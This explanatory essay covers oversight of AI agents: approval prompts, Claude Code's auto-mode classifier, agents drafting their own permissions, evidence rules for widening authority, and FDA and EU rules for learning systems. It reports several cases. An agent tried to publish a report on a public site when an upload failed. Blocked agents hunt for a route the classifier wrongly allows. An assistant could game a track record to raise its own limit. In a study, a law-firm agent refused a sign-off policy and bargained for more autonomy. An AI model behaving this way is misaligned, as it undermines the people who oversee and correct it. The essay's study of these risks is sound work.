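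The comparison has other weaknesses. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and they may take on harder tasks that need more correction. New users also start with manual approval by default, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they wanted.

Interrupting works best when mistakes can be undone. Programmers can test code before releasing it, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes software unusually easy to supervise. A manager who checks the refunds issued by the assistant an hour late can stop the next one but may not be able to recover the money already sent.

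The supplier can also change who approves actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier the default reviewer for new sessions on several plans, and in later versions it became the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions generally. Users can still choose another mode, but if they leave the settings alone, a model now approves most of the actions they once had to approve themselves.

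### An agent that drafts its own permissions

Claude Code can also recommend which permissions to add. Anthropic's *Commands*, the official reference, lists a feature that scans records of past sessions for common read-only commands and adds them to the project's allowlist, the list of commands that run without a prompt. The feature is a set of instructions given to Claude, so the model that needs the permissions also draws up the list. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, a walkthrough by a developer, gives the steps:

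1. Read up to 50 recent sessions from all of the user's projects.
2. Count how often the agent used each command or tool.
3. Keep the read-only ones, leaving out any that already run without a prompt or that could run arbitrary code.
4. Present up to 20 that appeared at least three times, with the most frequent first.
5. Add them to the project's settings file.

The user starts this process, but the official entry doesn't mention a separate confirmation before the rules take effect. Even a user who reads the list carefully sees only what the system selected, so the agent now holds some of the real authority over its own permissions.

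Restricting the list to read-only commands keeps the risk fairly low, though reading can still be the first step in a leak. A bigger weakness is that the feature counts how often the agent used a command, which is weak evidence that anyone thought about it. If a user approved the command three times by reflex, the feature can make that approval permanent. A team can also share a project's permission settings, so one programmer's habits may apply to everyone.

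Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a second feature, which drafts a description of the servers, storage and code repositories that the classifier should trust, and sometimes rules about what it should allow or block. The feature reads the project's files and the names of hosts and storage locations in commands Claude recently ran. The agent's past behaviour therefore informs where it may send data in future. The user must accept or discard the whole draft and can edit single entries only afterwards.

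Claude Code offers to run this second feature after the classifier has blocked several actions, if the user hasn't yet described their environment. The timing makes sense because such blocks are often mistakes that a better description would prevent. But the offer also prompts people to widen a limit just after it has blocked their work, when they may not be well placed to judge whether the limit was right.

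Anthropic has kept the agent from adopting such changes by itself. The classifier ignores trust settings stored in a project's own folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier's default rules also block the agent from modifying its own permission settings. After saving a draft, the setup feature offers to remove old rules that approve destructive commands, which would narrow the agent's permissions.

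Suppose the refund assistant had a similar feature. It might report that the manager had approved every refund of $50 to $80 for broken lamps, and offer a button to allow all such refunds in future. Only the manager could press the button, as Qin and colleagues' signature rule requires. To decide well, the manager would need to see which approvals later proved wrong and what else the new rule would allow.

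### Reviewing plans instead of steps

One possible remedy is to ask people about fewer, larger decisions. A single plan, presented before the work starts and describing the job in terms the user understands, can replace dozens of prompts. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans.

However, a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic didn't test whether people notice a dangerous step planted in a plan. A plan also can't cover everything that may go wrong. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Someone reviewing the original plan probably wouldn't have seen that step, but the classifier blocked it.

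Plan review therefore needs a gate that holds the agent to the plan. The manager could approve a plan for the day's late-parcel claims that states which orders it covers and the most each customer may receive, and the gate would block anything else.

### Rules written in advance

Another remedy is to have people set rules before the agent starts, when they have time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond them.

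One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
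| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an excess action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excess actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points lower than that of people with automated review. Only the difference from approving each action remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but any time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

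Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put the decision off until the action came up, and then they usually approved it. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. The private-information rule is the clearest example. No task required private information, so "never" would not have interfered with any task, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Keeping the choice open was understandable, because they couldn't know in advance what the day would involve.

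The experiment doesn't explain why rule-writers approved more often when asked. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, since they reported about as much control as the other groups. They were also asked only about actions that their own rules had sent back to them, so their approval rate is not fully comparable with those of the other groups.

Yan counts an action as excess if the assigned task didn't call for it, even if the participant was happy to have it done. For example, nearly everyone who was asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Some approvals may therefore be sensible decisions to let the assistant do more. Other changes of mind are harder to defend. In the matched cases where participants had first answered "never" and then written an "ask" rule, they approved 24 of 56 excess actions.

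People who approved every action did much better in Yan's study than Anthropic's testers, blocking 60% compared with 13.6%. Of the many differences between the studies, three seem likely to matter. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. This suggests people can be useful approvers if a system prompts them rarely, in words they understand, and mostly about cases that are really in doubt.

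A standing rule limits an agent only if it settles a decision in advance, as "Never refund more than the order's price" does. "Ask me about unusual refunds" postpones the decision until the user is busier. Yan suggests that a system could detect repeated approvals, such as messages to the same recipient, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. This is more modest than using models to predict a user's permission decisions, but the system would still be preparing its own permissions.

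### Automated review

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't argue to the classifier that a deletion is safe, as it could to a human approver, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. This is similar to having an auditor judge refunds without seeing the assistant's drafts.

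The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, which leans towards blocking, gives a yes or no, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%.

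With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to tidy up some code doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. The refund assistant's likely mistakes are more like these cases than like the obviously dangerous commands in the later experiment. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the 17% miss rate may be out of date.

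Even in that later experiment, the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The blogger Simon Willison pointed this out, though he agreed that the classifier is better than having people constantly approve actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The 13.6% result casts some doubt on how well that will work, unless they review such changes more carefully than the testers did.

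How a system handles a flagged action matters as much as its detection rate. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven excess actions for every participant in the automated-review group, but the participants then approved 46% of them. Claude Code normally returns a blocked action to the agent, which looks for another way to do the job. Claude Code goes back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. When blocks stand by default, people override fewer of the automated reviewer's correct detections. But an agent with many attempts might find a route that the reviewer wrongly accepts.

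### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In all of these methods, a person responds to something the AI has already proposed. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies an alternative in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

One study compared independent judgment with ordinary AI advice, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. Independent judgment was more accurate in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall, mainly because people who disagreed with the AI rarely changed their minds, even when it was right.

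This example applies their average rates to the shop. Suppose the manager alone is right about 80% of large claims, the assistant is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| First judgments | Share of claims | Then decided correctly, with advice | Then decided correctly, with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the assistant right | 18% | 34% | 71% |
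| Only the manager right | 8% | 80% | 47% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| All claims | 100% | 84.5% | 88.5% |

A second manager would have to look at 26% of the claims. In the datasets, the share ranged from about a fifth to almost a half. The method also does worse than advice whenever the AI is wrong, because the cases an AI gets wrong tend to be difficult for people too. It is worth using only if the AI is right most of the time. In the cases that Berger and colleagues studied, the AI was right 77% of the time.

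In this example, the assistant would be right more often (90% of the time) if it decided everything alone, so the shop would need some other reason to involve people. One is that the shop can adopt the assistant's answer only if at least one person has independently reached it, so a persuasive draft doesn't make that more likely. Managers also keep practising on complete cases, and the shop gets a record of how often they disagree with the assistant.

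Berger and colleagues recombined judgments from earlier experiments, so they didn't observe people who knew that a tiebreaker would follow. A busy manager who knew this might guess and count on a colleague to correct any mistake. The decisions also had only two possible answers, so the findings apply better to a choice between paying and refusing than to a choice among refunds, replacements and part payments.

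The method is impractical for a programmer facing hundreds of commands, but it might work better for the rarer decision to widen an agent's permissions. Before opening a drafted allowlist, a user could write down what they think the agent needs, then examine only the entries that differ from their list. This would make the user form a view before seeing the agent's, though nobody in these studies tried it.

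## Letting a track record widen authority

People deciding whether to widen an agent's permissions mostly go by its track record. Since they often decide in a hurry, some researchers would let software weigh the evidence. The operator sets an upper limit on the agent's authority once, and the software then raises or lowers that authority within the limit as the evidence changes.

Suppose the shop sets a ceiling of $200 for automatic refunds but starts the assistant at $50. During a burst of fraud the limit drops to $20, and a week later the fraud stops. In Qin and colleagues' design, someone has to sign before the limit can go back up. Under an evidence rule, the limit returns to $50 automatically and might rise to $100 after a good quarter.

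Zhang and Zhang allow this within limits. In their model, only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. Below it, authority may shrink at any time, but may grow only when the evidence meets conditions written into the grant. Whatever increase the software proposes, the agent gets only the part that lies within the ceiling:

current authority = proposed authority ∩ authority ceiling

The symbol ∩ stands for what two sets have in common. The grant also lists the kinds of change under which it remains in force. If it covers new memories but not a new model, switching models suspends it, even if the assistant asks for no more than before.

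Zhang and Zhang point out that if the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, the only security guarantee left is the ceiling. Suppose the shop raises the limit to $100 after 1,000 refund claims without a complaint. The assistant can meet that condition by paying every claim, because customers who get their money rarely complain. A tighter guarantee requires something the agent can't produce with its current authority, such as a result from an independent evaluator or a new human signature.

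A shop that uses an evidence rule should therefore choose a ceiling it would accept immediately, since a flaw in the rule could raise the assistant's limit to the full $200 at once. The benefit is that the rule requires fewer signatures, and people who have to sign too often stop reading what they sign. Automatic widening seems easier to defend when it restores a level that someone has already examined than when it grants one the assistant has never had, because nobody has seen how the assistant behaves at the new level.

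### From evidence to current authority

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* turns the idea into a working design:

1. The operator declares the authority ceiling.
2. The system collects evidence, such as test results and monitoring reports. An item counts only if it is valid, meaning genuine and still in date, and applicable, meaning that it covers the present system and conditions.
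3. The evidence that counts supports claims, such as "this assistant reliably spots duplicate refunds".
4. A separate policy translates the supported claims into current authority, which can never exceed the ceiling.
5. Whenever current authority changes, a version number goes up by one. Each approved action carries the number in force when it got its approval, and the gate refuses it if that number is out of date.

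Evidence about an assistant can be valid without applying to a new situation. If the shop tested its assistant on English emails and then opens a branch in France, the test results are still valid, but they don't cover French emails. The shop can therefore give the assistant less authority in the French branch without concluding that it has become worse.

The design's main example is a trading agent with a limit of $30,000 per order. The evidence for letting it trade alone came from normal market conditions.

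| Version | Market | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself |
| 2 | Unlike anything in the evidence | Propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, for a person to approve |
| 3 | Normal again | The same as in version 1 |

The agent's model, prompt, tools, credentials and ceiling stayed the same throughout. Only the market changed, so the evidence stopped applying and then applied again.

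In a separate test, an order was approved under version 1, authority then shrank, and the gate refused the order before it reached the simulated broker. Without the version number, a queued order could have gone through on an outdated approval. An approval from version 1 also stays invalid under version 3, even though the limits are the same again. The agent has to request a new approval, which prevents a forgotten order from going through when the market recovers.

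How much authority the agent kept depended on the policy as well as the evidence. In another test with the same change in the market, a more tolerant policy still allowed the agent to place live orders of up to $5,000. Somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept, but they can do so in advance and in writing.

The design can respond only to changes that someone has noticed. If a new kind of fraud reaches the shop and no monitor detects it, the version number stays the same and the old limit still applies. A check at the gate also cannot recall an order that an outside broker has already accepted.

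The tests show that the software follows its own rules when the experimenter feeds it a change. They don't show that the rules are good, or that anyone would detect such changes in time. In none of the tests does an agent earn authority by performing well. The trading agent got its $10,000 limit back because the market calmed down, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* lists staged expansion from a lower starting point as untested.

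### Why a learning update puts authority in question

The same reasoning applies when the agent changes but the market doesn't. Suppose the trading agent learns from simulated trades and revises its memory, its routing rules and its skill for placing orders. It keeps the same name, credentials and owner, and may well be better at its job. But the tests that justified its authority were run on the earlier version. They are still genuine records of that version but may provide little evidence about the new one. The design therefore works out the agent's authority again after any update that could affect it.

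After such an update, the operator's most cautious option is to limit the agent to recommendations until it passes new tests. The operator can also keep only the permissions that the earlier evidence still supports. For example, if the shop's assistant has learned a new way to read courier reports, the shop might suspend automatic refunds for lost parcels but keep them for duplicate charges. Alternatively, the operator can design the original tests to cover a whole class of updates, so that the agent keeps its authority as long as its updates stay within that class.

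An update can also move an ability from one part of the system to another. If the software around a model has always blocked refunds above $50, training may teach the model to stop proposing them. The design keeps the software block in place, however closely the model learns to imitate it.

None of this has been tested on a system that learns on the job. The closest test, run in a simulated setting, replaced the trading agent's model with a less examined one, and the agent's authority shrank as intended. That was a single, clearly labelled change, whereas learning on the job produces many small ones. The system can identify which evidence each change affects only if someone has listed the dependencies beforehand. If nobody recorded that the duplicate-charge tests depend on the assistant's memory, the assistant will keep the same authority even after it stores a bad memory.

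### Predicting what a person would allow

A developer can also train a system to make the permission decision instead of setting rules for evidence. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a person would let an agent share a particular piece of data. For example, an agent booking a domestic flight might need to share a date of birth, but a dishonest booking tool might also request a passport number, which the flight doesn't require.

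In the study, 205 people trained an imaginary personal assistant by deciding what it could share in situations involving health, money, entertainment and other matters. Each person's choices were fairly consistent within a context and often resembled other people's. The predictor uses both patterns. It combines a language model, which generalises from the user's own past decisions, with collaborative filtering, which draws on the decisions of users with similar preferences, much as a film service recommends films.

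The predictor agreed with people's actual choices 85.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.9% for users with no history, and a history of one to four requests improved that by 10.8%. Accuracy reached 94.4% when it answered only where it was confident.

At 1,000 decisions a day, 85.1% accuracy means 149 mistakes, and 66.9% means 331. A predictor with a tenth of the overall error rate, which a current model might achieve, would still make about 15.

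Some mistakes are worse than others. Wu and colleagues also report a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. If these refer to decisions to share, which is the natural reading, the figures together imply roughly this for each 1,000 decisions:

| | Predictor shares | Predictor withholds |
|---|---|---|
| User would share | 593 | 103 |
| User would withhold | 46 | 258 |

The 103 needless refusals are a nuisance that the user can correct, but the other 46 mistakes send out data the user wanted to keep private. Over a year, these disclosures would add up to nearly 17,000.

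Limiting the predictor to confident answers helps, but it leaves the other decisions to the user. It is unclear whether the study's figure of 74.1% of the data is the share the predictor answered or the share it left out. If the predictor answered 741 of the 1,000 decisions, about 41 would be wrong and the user would make the other 259. If it answered only 259, about 15 would be wrong and the user would face 741 prompts a day.

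Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, and Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little. A predictor that learns from careless approvals will reproduce them. If the shop's manager approves 97% of drafts, a predictor trained on those decisions could reach 97% accuracy by approving everything. If it replaces the manager's approval, each wrong "yes" allows an action that nobody authorised. It is safer to use the predictor to decide which requests to show the manager first, or to choose among actions already within the ceiling.

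### Predicting what a task needs

*AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) uses prediction more modestly. It estimates what model, visible text, tools, permissions, memory and budget an agent needs for a task, and starts the agent with little more than that. If the agent fails, the system diagnoses which of these was lacking and expands only that one. After a success, it can remove one element at a time and rerun the task to see whether the agent needed it.

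The system's authority may expand only within a list of limits set from outside. If the system predicts that more authority would help, it can request it but can't approve the request itself. In the shop, AgentBetta might correctly find that the assistant failed to settle an $80 claim because it lacked permission to pay $80. That finding is no reason to give the assistant permission, since the shop withheld it on purpose.

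On Babu's own benchmark, the agent completed 91.38% of tasks. It typically had no tools available, compared with five for an agent that had everything available from the start. When trials removed something after a success, the agent still succeeded in 56.41% of them. A good record therefore doesn't show that the agent needed all the permissions it had, and an operator could use that record to take some away. However, the results varied across benchmarks, and repeating the test with another family of models didn't produce the same ranking of configurations by accuracy.

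### How many clean cases a grant needs

None of these systems removes the need to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose the assistant has a fixed chance p of handling a case wrongly, and that cases are independent. The chance of n cases in a row without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

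(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hence np ≈ 3, or:

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

| Clean cases | Error rates ruled out | Time needed at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 3 days |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 1 month |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 10 months |

A single error among the cases would raise the last requirement from 30,000 to about 47,000.

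How far down the table an operator should go depends on what an error costs. If the assistant pays 100 refunds a day of up to $200 each, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 loses the shop at most $20 a day on average. The shop might reasonably be satisfied with 3,000 clean cases. An agent whose mistake could empty the company's account would need far more than 30,000 clean cases, and a firm limit would be a better safeguard than a long record.

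A case also counts as clean only if someone has checked it. At five minutes each, 30,000 checks take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. If the checker misses half the errors, the shop needs twice as many cases for the same bound. The manager's past approvals can't replace these checks, because people approve nearly everything whether or not they have looked.

### Why a clean record can mislead

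An automatic rule can raise the limit when it shouldn't, even if the checking is perfect. Suppose the shop raises the limit as soon as the assistant's last 300 cases are all clean, and the assistant gets one case in a hundred wrong. It has only a 5% chance of passing on its first 300 cases, but the rule is applied again after every case, so the assistant will eventually pass by luck. On average this takes about 1,940 cases, or less than three weeks at 100 a day. The formula assumes the shop fixes the test's length in advance, so a rule that runs all year should count every case since the last update, including errors, and limit how often the assistant may try again.

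Learning causes a deeper difficulty because it can change p. If the assistant updates its skills every week and handles 700 cases between updates, the current version never has a record of more than 700 cases. Even if all of them are free of errors, they can't rule out an error rate of 1 in 250. Earlier cases are still evidence, but how much they count depends on what the update changed, which the formula doesn't capture. The shop could freeze the assistant for ten months to collect 30,000 cases on one version, but it would lose ten months of improvement.

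Conditions also change. A clean record from January to October is weak evidence about December, when the shop takes on temporary staff, parcels go missing and fraudsters know that everyone is busy. Cases may not be independent either. If a faulty batch of lamps produces ten claims that the assistant handles in the same way, they are closer to one case than to ten. If all 30,000 cases came in such groups of ten, they would count as about 3,000 independent cases, and the bound would be ten times weaker.

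The most awkward problem with widening authority is that the track record comes from narrower authority. Thirty thousand correct refunds of up to $50 don't show how the assistant handles a $200 claim, and a higher limit will attract people who had no reason to cheat for $50. The shop can partly get around this by having the assistant draft decisions on larger claims while someone else decides them without seeing the drafts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes simulated trading as the equivalent for traders and notes that it leaves out orders that only partly go through, trades that move the market, and irreversible losses. Drafts have the same weakness, since customers don't adapt to payments the assistant isn't yet making.

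A capable agent may also recognise when someone is testing it and behave differently. The evidence would then mislead even though it was valid and applicable, and the design has no way to represent this.

The proposal's remedy is to widen authority in small steps, separately for each kind of action, and preferably where the operator can reverse the effects. Success with broken lamps would count towards a higher limit for broken lamps, but not towards paying in foreign currencies. The proposal also suggests taking authority away faster than the agent gains it. Both suggestions are sensible, but each step needs its own evidence, so more steps require more cases.

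### Agents that argue from their own record

An agent can also use its record to argue for its own autonomy. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) gives the example of an agent at a law firm that decides which documents are privileged, meaning that the firm may withhold them from the other side in a lawsuit. According to its instructions, a managing partner has given it the right to make these decisions alone, and associates check about 2% of them each week and agree with it about 99.1% of the time.

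Another AI model plays a junior partner who wants a person to sign off on every decision, and whose only reason is a colleague's remark over lunch. The agent cites its success rate and recommends keeping the weekly checks. When asked to argue against full review, it says that 99.1% agreement leaves reviewers little to improve. When the partner says that sign-off may become the firm's policy, the agent refuses to comply and asks for a written commitment to extend its autonomy. When told that the firm might build a technical gate, the agent says it would press for a way to let urgent documents bypass the gate. A judge model scored the agent's resistance at 9 out of 10.

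The researchers had supplied the record and invited the agent to argue from it, so the agent did not come up with the idea unprompted. This is also a selected example. The researchers trained versions of the open model Qwen3.5-35B on different sets of principles. A "virtuous" version was trained to value its own judgement and dignity, a "subordinate" one was trained to defer to people, and a control was trained only to be helpful. Each version went through 50 scenarios twice, with up to ten rounds of pressure to give something up. Ten of the scenarios concerned independence from oversight.

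In a second test, the agent read an inbox containing a notice that its actions would now need approval. The judge recorded whether the agent objected, and counted asking someone to reconsider as an objection. Each version produced 480 responses. The researchers repeated this test, but not the conversations, with versions of Mistral Large.

| Version | Average resistance to oversight, out of 10 (Qwen) | Objected to the approval step (Qwen) | Objected to the approval step (Mistral Large) |
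|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 6.15 | 42.1% | 55.8% |
| Virtuous | 6.60 | 36.0% | 44.4% |
| Subordinate | 5.65 | 13.8% | 24.4% |

Scores between 5 and 7 mean that the agent argued or bargained without flatly refusing, so arguing for autonomy was typical of all three versions and the 9 was well above average. The differences in the first column are small enough to be chance. Across all five kinds of scenario, which included shutdown and the loss of tools among others, the virtuous version resisted significantly more than the others. But the version trained only to be helpful objected to the approval step most often with both models, which suggests that the aim of finishing its work may be enough to make an agent defend its autonomy, even without training in self-respect.

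The setting also mattered, as the virtuous Qwen version objected in 8.8% of responses at one fictional organisation and 55.0% at another. The researchers trained these models for the experiment, so the rates don't apply to commercial assistants.

Training an agent never to object can lead it to approve harmful requests. In a separate test of harmful workplace requests, such as approving a contaminated batch of goods, the subordinate Qwen version gave the harmful authorisation in 63.0% of runs, against 8.5% for the virtuous version. An operator may be better off with an agent that can argue against a request but has no power to do more than that.

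The shop's assistant might be right to ask for a higher limit, since it sees every claim that waits needlessly for the manager. Someone else should still collect the figures and work out what they imply. The law firm's agent had handled a case with 412,000 documents, so at 99.1% agreement, an associate who read them all would have disagreed with it about 3,700 times.

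## How regulators separate permitted learning from new authority

Medical regulators had to deal with software that changes until its test results no longer apply before most shops did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer that makes a significant change generally has to apply again. This works for an artificial hip, but less well for software that the manufacturer wants to retrain on data from new patients.

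In 2022, Congress let medical device manufacturers get permission for changes in advance. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a change to an approved device needs no further application if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved.

### What a change plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan for an AI device, and FDA's current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

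- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states how often the manufacturer expects to make changes, whether a person or the software itself will install them, and whether every device will get the same ones. The FDA advises manufacturers to keep the list short and each entry specific enough to test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change: which data it will use, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will install the update and inform users. The manufacturer sets the pass marks before it has any results.
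- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol reduces the risks. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, adds that it should cover the changes' collective impact as well as each one separately.

Every planned change must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer can plan to make a device more accurate, connect it to more types of scanner, or improve its results for a group of patients it already covers. It normally can't plan to give the device a new medical purpose, because the FDA would struggle to judge in advance whether the device would still be safe and effective.

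The plan restricts what the device may learn, so it resembles Ferreira's set of admissible updates more than a gate that checks individual actions. Changing the plan generally requires a new application, so the manufacturer can't extend the list of permitted changes alone. The manufacturer also has to follow the protocol exactly. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, which the plan permits, but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new application.

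The FDA is willing to consider plans in which the software installs its own updates, though it suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on those updates. It also accepts that a device may adapt differently at each hospital, if the plan states which local conditions justify a change.

### A patient monitor that learns to predict

Another of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The new version's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, may fall below the original's by no more than a set margin.

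The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. The retrained model detects 1,790 of 2,000 episodes of instability, or 89.5%. The 95% confidence interval, about 88.2% to 90.8%, is entirely above 88%, so the new version passes. If the manufacturer had tested only 400 episodes and got the same 89.5%, the interval would start at about 86.5% and the version would fail. The plan therefore determines both how well an update must perform and how much evidence it needs.

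The manufacturer has to compare each version with the original device. If it were allowed to compare each version with the previous one instead, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five updates, with each update losing only 2 percentage points and passing its test.

If the retrained model meets both targets, the manufacturer can install it, update the labelling and inform users without a new application. In the FDA's contrasting scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but can now also predict instability before it begins. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again before advertising this as a medical function, even though the model gained the capability through ordinary retraining. Such a prediction might also need a different response from staff than an alarm about a patient who is already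 unstable.

A change in who uses the device can also fall outside a plan. In one FDA example, software helps primary care providers assess skin lesions, and its plan allows the manufacturer to add new smartphones and tablets that meet certain camera specifications. A version that patients use themselves would need a new application because it brings risks that the original plan didn't consider. This example comes closest to specifying the human's role, but none of the examples covers a provider who still uses the device and has stopped questioning it.

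Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They believe unidentified barriers are holding manufacturers back, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), a news report on the study. One possible barrier is that a manufacturer can't write a useful plan without knowing in advance what its model will learn. That is easier to know for a narrow image classifier than for a general language model. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI.

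The FDA (2026) has since published a discussion paper on such devices. It proposes assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, an approach the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Much would depend on how the FDA measured independence. The ventilator software only recommends settings, which a healthcare provider then enters, but in a hospital where staff enter every recommendation without checking it, the software effectively controls the ventilator.

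### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented.

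The provider of a credit-scoring system could therefore plan to retrain it every month on new repayment records, within stated limits on accuracy. Using the scores to rank job applicants would be a new purpose and require a new assessment. The Act's preamble describes the exempt changes as adaptations in how a system carries out its functions, which covers improved credit scoring, but a provider probably could not avoid the new assessment by listing the new purpose among its planned changes.

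The AI Act differs from the FDA's arrangement mainly in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a device's plan before the manufacturer can use it, while under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Authorities can investigate later, but if a provider writes a plan that permits broad changes, they may not object until the system has been learning for some time.

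Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loops that remain. For example, a lender that refuses everyone with a low score never finds out which of them would have repaid, so it can't use its records to correct a score that was too low. A refund assistant that learns from the manager's approvals has the same problem. If 100 of its 1,000 drafts are wrong and the manager catches 60, the assistant learns from 40 mistakes marked as correct. That number rises to 90 if the manager grows less careful and catches only 10.

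Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system gives recommendations. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

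These are sensible requirements, but they mostly concern what people are able to do. The Act sets no minimum for how often overseers must catch a bad recommendation. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they could refuse any command.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the latest amendments left it unchanged, apart from provisions with their own dates. Those amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. They postponed the high-risk duties to the following dates:

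| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write the technical standards that providers will use to show compliance.

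Older systems may stay exempt for longer. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before its cutoff date generally comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments also clarify this grace period. The preamble equates a significant change with a substantial modification. For a learning system released in 2026, it could be hard to determine whether learning ends the exemption, because the system may never have had a first assessment in which its provider could have planned the changes.

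### When a score is already a decision

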